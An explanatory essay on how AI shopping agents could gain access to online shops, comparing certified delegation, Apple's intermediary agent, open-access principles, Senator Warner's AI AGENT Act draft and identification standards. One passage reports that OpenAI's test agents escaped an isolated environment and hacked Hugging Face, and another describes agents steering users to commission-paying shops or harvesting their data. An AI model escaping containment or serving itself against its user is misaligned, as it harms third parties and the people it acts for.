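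Other assumptions favour certification. The table of parameters includes no cost for running the scheme, and a cost above 0.87 would eliminate its advantage over user control. The best standard is also stricter than a provider would choose to meet, and the paper suggests subsidies or reduced liability to make up the difference. Finally, the fallback is assumed to depend only on what the customer and provider invest. In practice, an agent probably works better on a well-built website even if the shop doesn't cooperate. Improving the site would then strengthen the other side's bargaining position, so the shop would have less reason to improve it.

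The paper also tested 14 variations of the model. Providers invested less under platform control than under user control in all of them, and certified delegation came out best in 13. The results therefore don't seem to depend heavily on the chosen numbers, but they could still depend on the model's structure, which the variations mostly keep. The hold-up argument is convincing without any simulation, but the size of the benefit from certification depends mostly on the model's assumptions.

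### Who would certify agents

*Delegation Rights* considers the shop, a government agency and independent auditors as possible certifiers. The shop knows its own systems best but could use safety rules to keep out competitors. A government agency has more authority but may be too slow. Where the platform competes with the agents, *Delegation Rights* leans towards independent auditors under public oversight, which seems right. On Android, by contrast, Google writes the conditions for rivals to Gemini. Android's certificate also gives an agent rights only against Google, whereas certified delegation would give it rights against the shop.

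The standard should depend on the task. An agent that compares prices might need only a light check, while one that pays or sends messages would need a stricter check and separate permission from the user. If the shop suspends a certified agent, it should have to give logged technical reasons, and the agent's provider should be able to appeal.

Certifiers will approve some dangerous agents and reject some safe ones. In the model, a certifier that wants to be more confident before approving an agent has to apply a stricter standard than the published one. This would keep out more dangerous agents but also more safe ones, and small providers would probably be least able to afford the work of meeting it.

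### Apple's agent in the middle

Apple describes its alternative in one paragraph of its response to the Commission's Android draft. Rival assistants would send their requests to an "AI-native trusted OS agent" instead of getting direct access to apps and personal data.

If the customer asked ChatGPT about the coffee grinder, for instance, Apple's agent could open the shop's app, read the member price and send ChatGPT only that number.

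Apple offers rivals the same ways of starting an assistant and the same interface elements as its own services, but not the same actions. If Siri could compare seven shops directly while ChatGPT had to send seven requests through Apple's agent, ChatGPT would probably be slower. If Apple's agent misunderstood "cheapest including delivery", the customer might well blame ChatGPT.

Apple says developers could then compete on the quality of their AI instead of on privileged access. That argument would be more convincing if Siri had to use the same intermediary on the same terms, but the paragraph includes no such commitment. Apple would also learn what its competitors' customers want to do in other apps.

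The proposal also leaves the shop's dispute with the customer unresolved. It determines how ChatGPT reaches the shop's app on an iPhone, but the shop could refuse both ChatGPT and Apple's agent.

### Should a shop have to justify a refusal?

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that American law treats a customer's agent too much like a scraper, a program that copies web pages in bulk, usually for someone else's benefit. It proposes three principles:

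- **Delegation.** If a user may access something, her authenticated agent should normally be able to do so for her.
- **Transparency.** Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why. Agents should identify themselves and show that a user has authorised them.
- **Proportional restriction.** A platform may restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk. The restriction has to help, no milder measure may be enough, and the costs must not outweigh the benefits.

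Server load, fraud and other people's privacy would be good reasons for restricting agents' access, but protecting a market position would not be, and lost advertising probably wouldn't be either. The paper compares an agent to an ad blocker, which people may legally use. The comparison works well for one customer, but if most customers sent agents, the shop would have to replace its advertising revenue. The paper has no complete plan for replacing it, though it suggests licences and very small automatic payments by agents.

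A shop might object that it should be able to forbid agents because it can already forbid customers from sharing an account with a friend. The paper replies that the friend might otherwise have paid for what they get for free, while an AI agent would never have been a customer. This is true of the software but less so of the company behind it, which may charge a subscription for the agent and want to learn from what the agent sees. The paper would treat collecting training data while doing the user's task as a breach of the delegation, but the shop would struggle to detect it.

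Existing American law offers agents only limited help. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, might act against a shop that advertises open access while secretly slowing agents down, because this could deceive customers. The FTC would find it much harder to act against a shop that openly refuses agents. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors.

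The paper therefore looks to legislation and mentions two bills with related aims. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, introduced in 2021, sought to stop dominant platforms from favouring their own products. The ACCESS Act of 2025 concerns interoperability and moving data between platforms. A newer bill addresses agents directly.

### The AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Warner cited the attack when presenting the bill, which went to the Senate's commerce committee.

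*AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner's office published in June, would let users of large online services appoint an agent to shop, manage posts and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". It covers services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. A platform with its own agent would have to give competing agents functionally equivalent access.

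Agent providers would have to register with the FTC first. The FTC could let them register by declaring that they comply. The FTC or an independent certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, which seems to allow an agent to operate unchecked for almost six months. A certifier couldn't get most of its revenue from any one agent provider or large platform.

The shop would keep several ways to protect itself:

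- It could refuse agents from unregistered providers and agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud.
- It could set security and privacy standards, which the FTC would publish.
- It could charge for heavy use, in reasonable proportion to the cost, complexity and risk.

If the shop refused an agent under its security standards, it would have to send its reasons to the FTC and the agent's provider. The provider would have 14 days (a provisional figure) to fix the problem, and could appeal. The FTC could grant access if it found the refusal arbitrary or unsupported by the information the shop had submitted.

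This resembles certified delegation, with the FTC overseeing it. The draft counts a person who runs an agent for personal use as a provider, so a hobbyist with an open-source agent would have to register with a federal agency before using it at a large shop.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft bill has agents enter through a separate "door" and doesn't address an agent controlling the user's own browser, which is the technique at issue between Amazon and Perplexity. The bill also doesn't specify who pays for an agent's mistakes, though it would set up a group of agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from those mistakes.

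### Agents that act only for their user

An agent with a right of access can still act against its user's interests. If one of the seven shops pays the provider a commission, the agent might recommend that shop's grinder even though another costs less.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish platform agents from agent advocates in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. A platform agent serves the company that controls it, and that company may profit from both the user and the shops. An agent advocate acts only for the user, and could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect platform agents to dominate by default because the large platforms already have the users, data and money.

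Under one proposal, governments would support AI models and computing power that platforms don't own, so that small companies could build agents without depending on a competitor. The proposal also includes open technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from blocking agents on their ordinary pages. Independent clearinghouses would process transactions between agents and watch for fraud, collusion and prompt injection.

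Clearinghouses might become powerful intermediaries themselves. Kapoor and colleagues doubt this because a clearinghouse would do only one job, whereas platforms bundle many. But they also compare clearinghouses to payment systems, where a few card networks have become very powerful while doing roughly one job.

They acknowledge that nobody can yet guarantee an AI agent's loyalty, and that a company could start with a loyal agent and later make it less loyal. Two of them, Kolt and Lazar, also co-wrote the paper on normative infrastructure, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent support for open access.

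Warner's draft would legally require agents to be loyal to their users. An agent couldn't benefit itself at a user's expense or use her data for advertising, and she couldn't waive these protections by accepting terms of service. This seems more achievable in the near term than publicly funded models. It would still be hard to enforce, because a customer who gets a decent product at a decent price has little reason to suspect that the agent passed over a better offer.

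### How a shop could recognise an agent

All these proposals work better if the shop can tell the customer's agent from a scraper. According to figures from the internet company Cloudflare, cited in the normative infrastructure paper, bots collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users. A shop that admitted any bot labeled as an agent could let in many scrapers.

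A cryptographic signature shows who sent a request and is much harder to fake than a browser's user-agent string, which any program can copy. The agent provider signs each request with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature with a matching public key that the provider publishes. The signature doesn't show whether a customer authorised the request or whether the agent is safe.

For the customer's permission, the shop could use OAuth 2.0, the system behind many requests to connect one online service to another:

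1. The agent sends the customer to the shop's own login page.
2. The shop asks whether the agent may, for example, read prices and fill a basket but not place orders.
3. If she agrees, the shop gives the agent a token, a digital pass that covers only those actions and can expire after an hour.
4. The agent shows the token with each request and never needs her password.
5. If she changes her mind, the shop cancels the token.

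The shop can then count requests for each token and slow down an agent that makes too many. Both sides can also record what the agent did and which permission it used. These records would help if the customer later disputed an order.

Several organisations maintain standards for parts of this process:

| What the shop wants to know or do | Standard | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell bots which pages to avoid | Robots Exclusion Protocol (robots.txt) | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) |
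| Verify who sent a request | HTTP Message Signatures | IETF |
| Limit what an agent may do | OAuth 2.0, with an extension for detailed permissions | IETF |
| Confirm which user has logged in | OpenID Connect | OpenID Foundation |
| Check a certificate from a third party | Verifiable Credentials and Decentralized Identifiers | World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) |

Many websites already use OAuth, OpenID Connect and robots.txt, though following robots.txt is voluntary. Since 2025, an IETF working group has been developing Web Bot Auth, a way for bots to sign their requests. In July 2026, the normative infrastructure paper still described agent identification as an extension of existing standards. Warner's draft would have NIST, the US standards agency, choose suitable open protocols or publish its own where none exist.

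Agents, like Perplexity's at Amazon, have little reason to identify themselves if shops then block them, so identification needs to be paired with limits on when shops can refuse agents. The normative infrastructure paper suggests that where people can browse without logging in, an agent should be able to prove that someone authorised it without revealing who.

### A price-comparison agent that a large shop wants to block

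For the coffee grinder, the proposals lead to quite different results:

| Proposal | Can the agent read the member price? | What the shop can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Platform control | Only if the shop agrees | Refuse the agent just because it ignores adverts |
| User control | Yes | Object if the agent goes beyond the customer's own rights |
| Certified delegation | Yes, once certified | Limit its traffic, or suspend it with evidence of a breach |
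| Apple's intermediary | Only through Apple's agent, and only if the shop agrees | Refuse Apple's agent too |
| Normative infrastructure | Yes, if it identifies itself | Restrict it as far as a concrete risk requires |
| AI AGENT Act draft | Yes, once the provider registers, if the shop is large enough | Charge for heavy use, or refuse it on security grounds subject to appeal |
| Agent advocates | Yes, if regulators forbid blocking | Probably insist on credentials |

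The shop's complaint about its servers may be valid. The normative infrastructure paper reports that platforms said an agent answering one question can cause 20 times as much traffic as a person. But a limit on requests or a modest fee would deal with the extra traffic, so it doesn't justify a ban.

Certified delegation seems to handle this case best, if the certifier is independent. Reading a price carries little risk, and the shop could ask the customer to confirm before the agent buys anything. User control would protect the shop too little from badly made agents, while platform control would let the shop refuse a safe agent to protect its advertising.

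The shop might respond by requiring a fingerprint before it shows any member price. Warner's draft prohibits interface changes that are meant to unreasonably deny agents access, or that substantially have that effect. The shop would say that the fingerprint protects customers from stolen passwords, and the FTC would have to decide whether that was the real reason. It could first check whether the shop's own assistant also needs a fingerprint.

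The shop could also stop offering member prices. It gives members a discount because they tend to come back, browse and buy other things, and a customer whose agent checks seven shops for every purchase does none of this.
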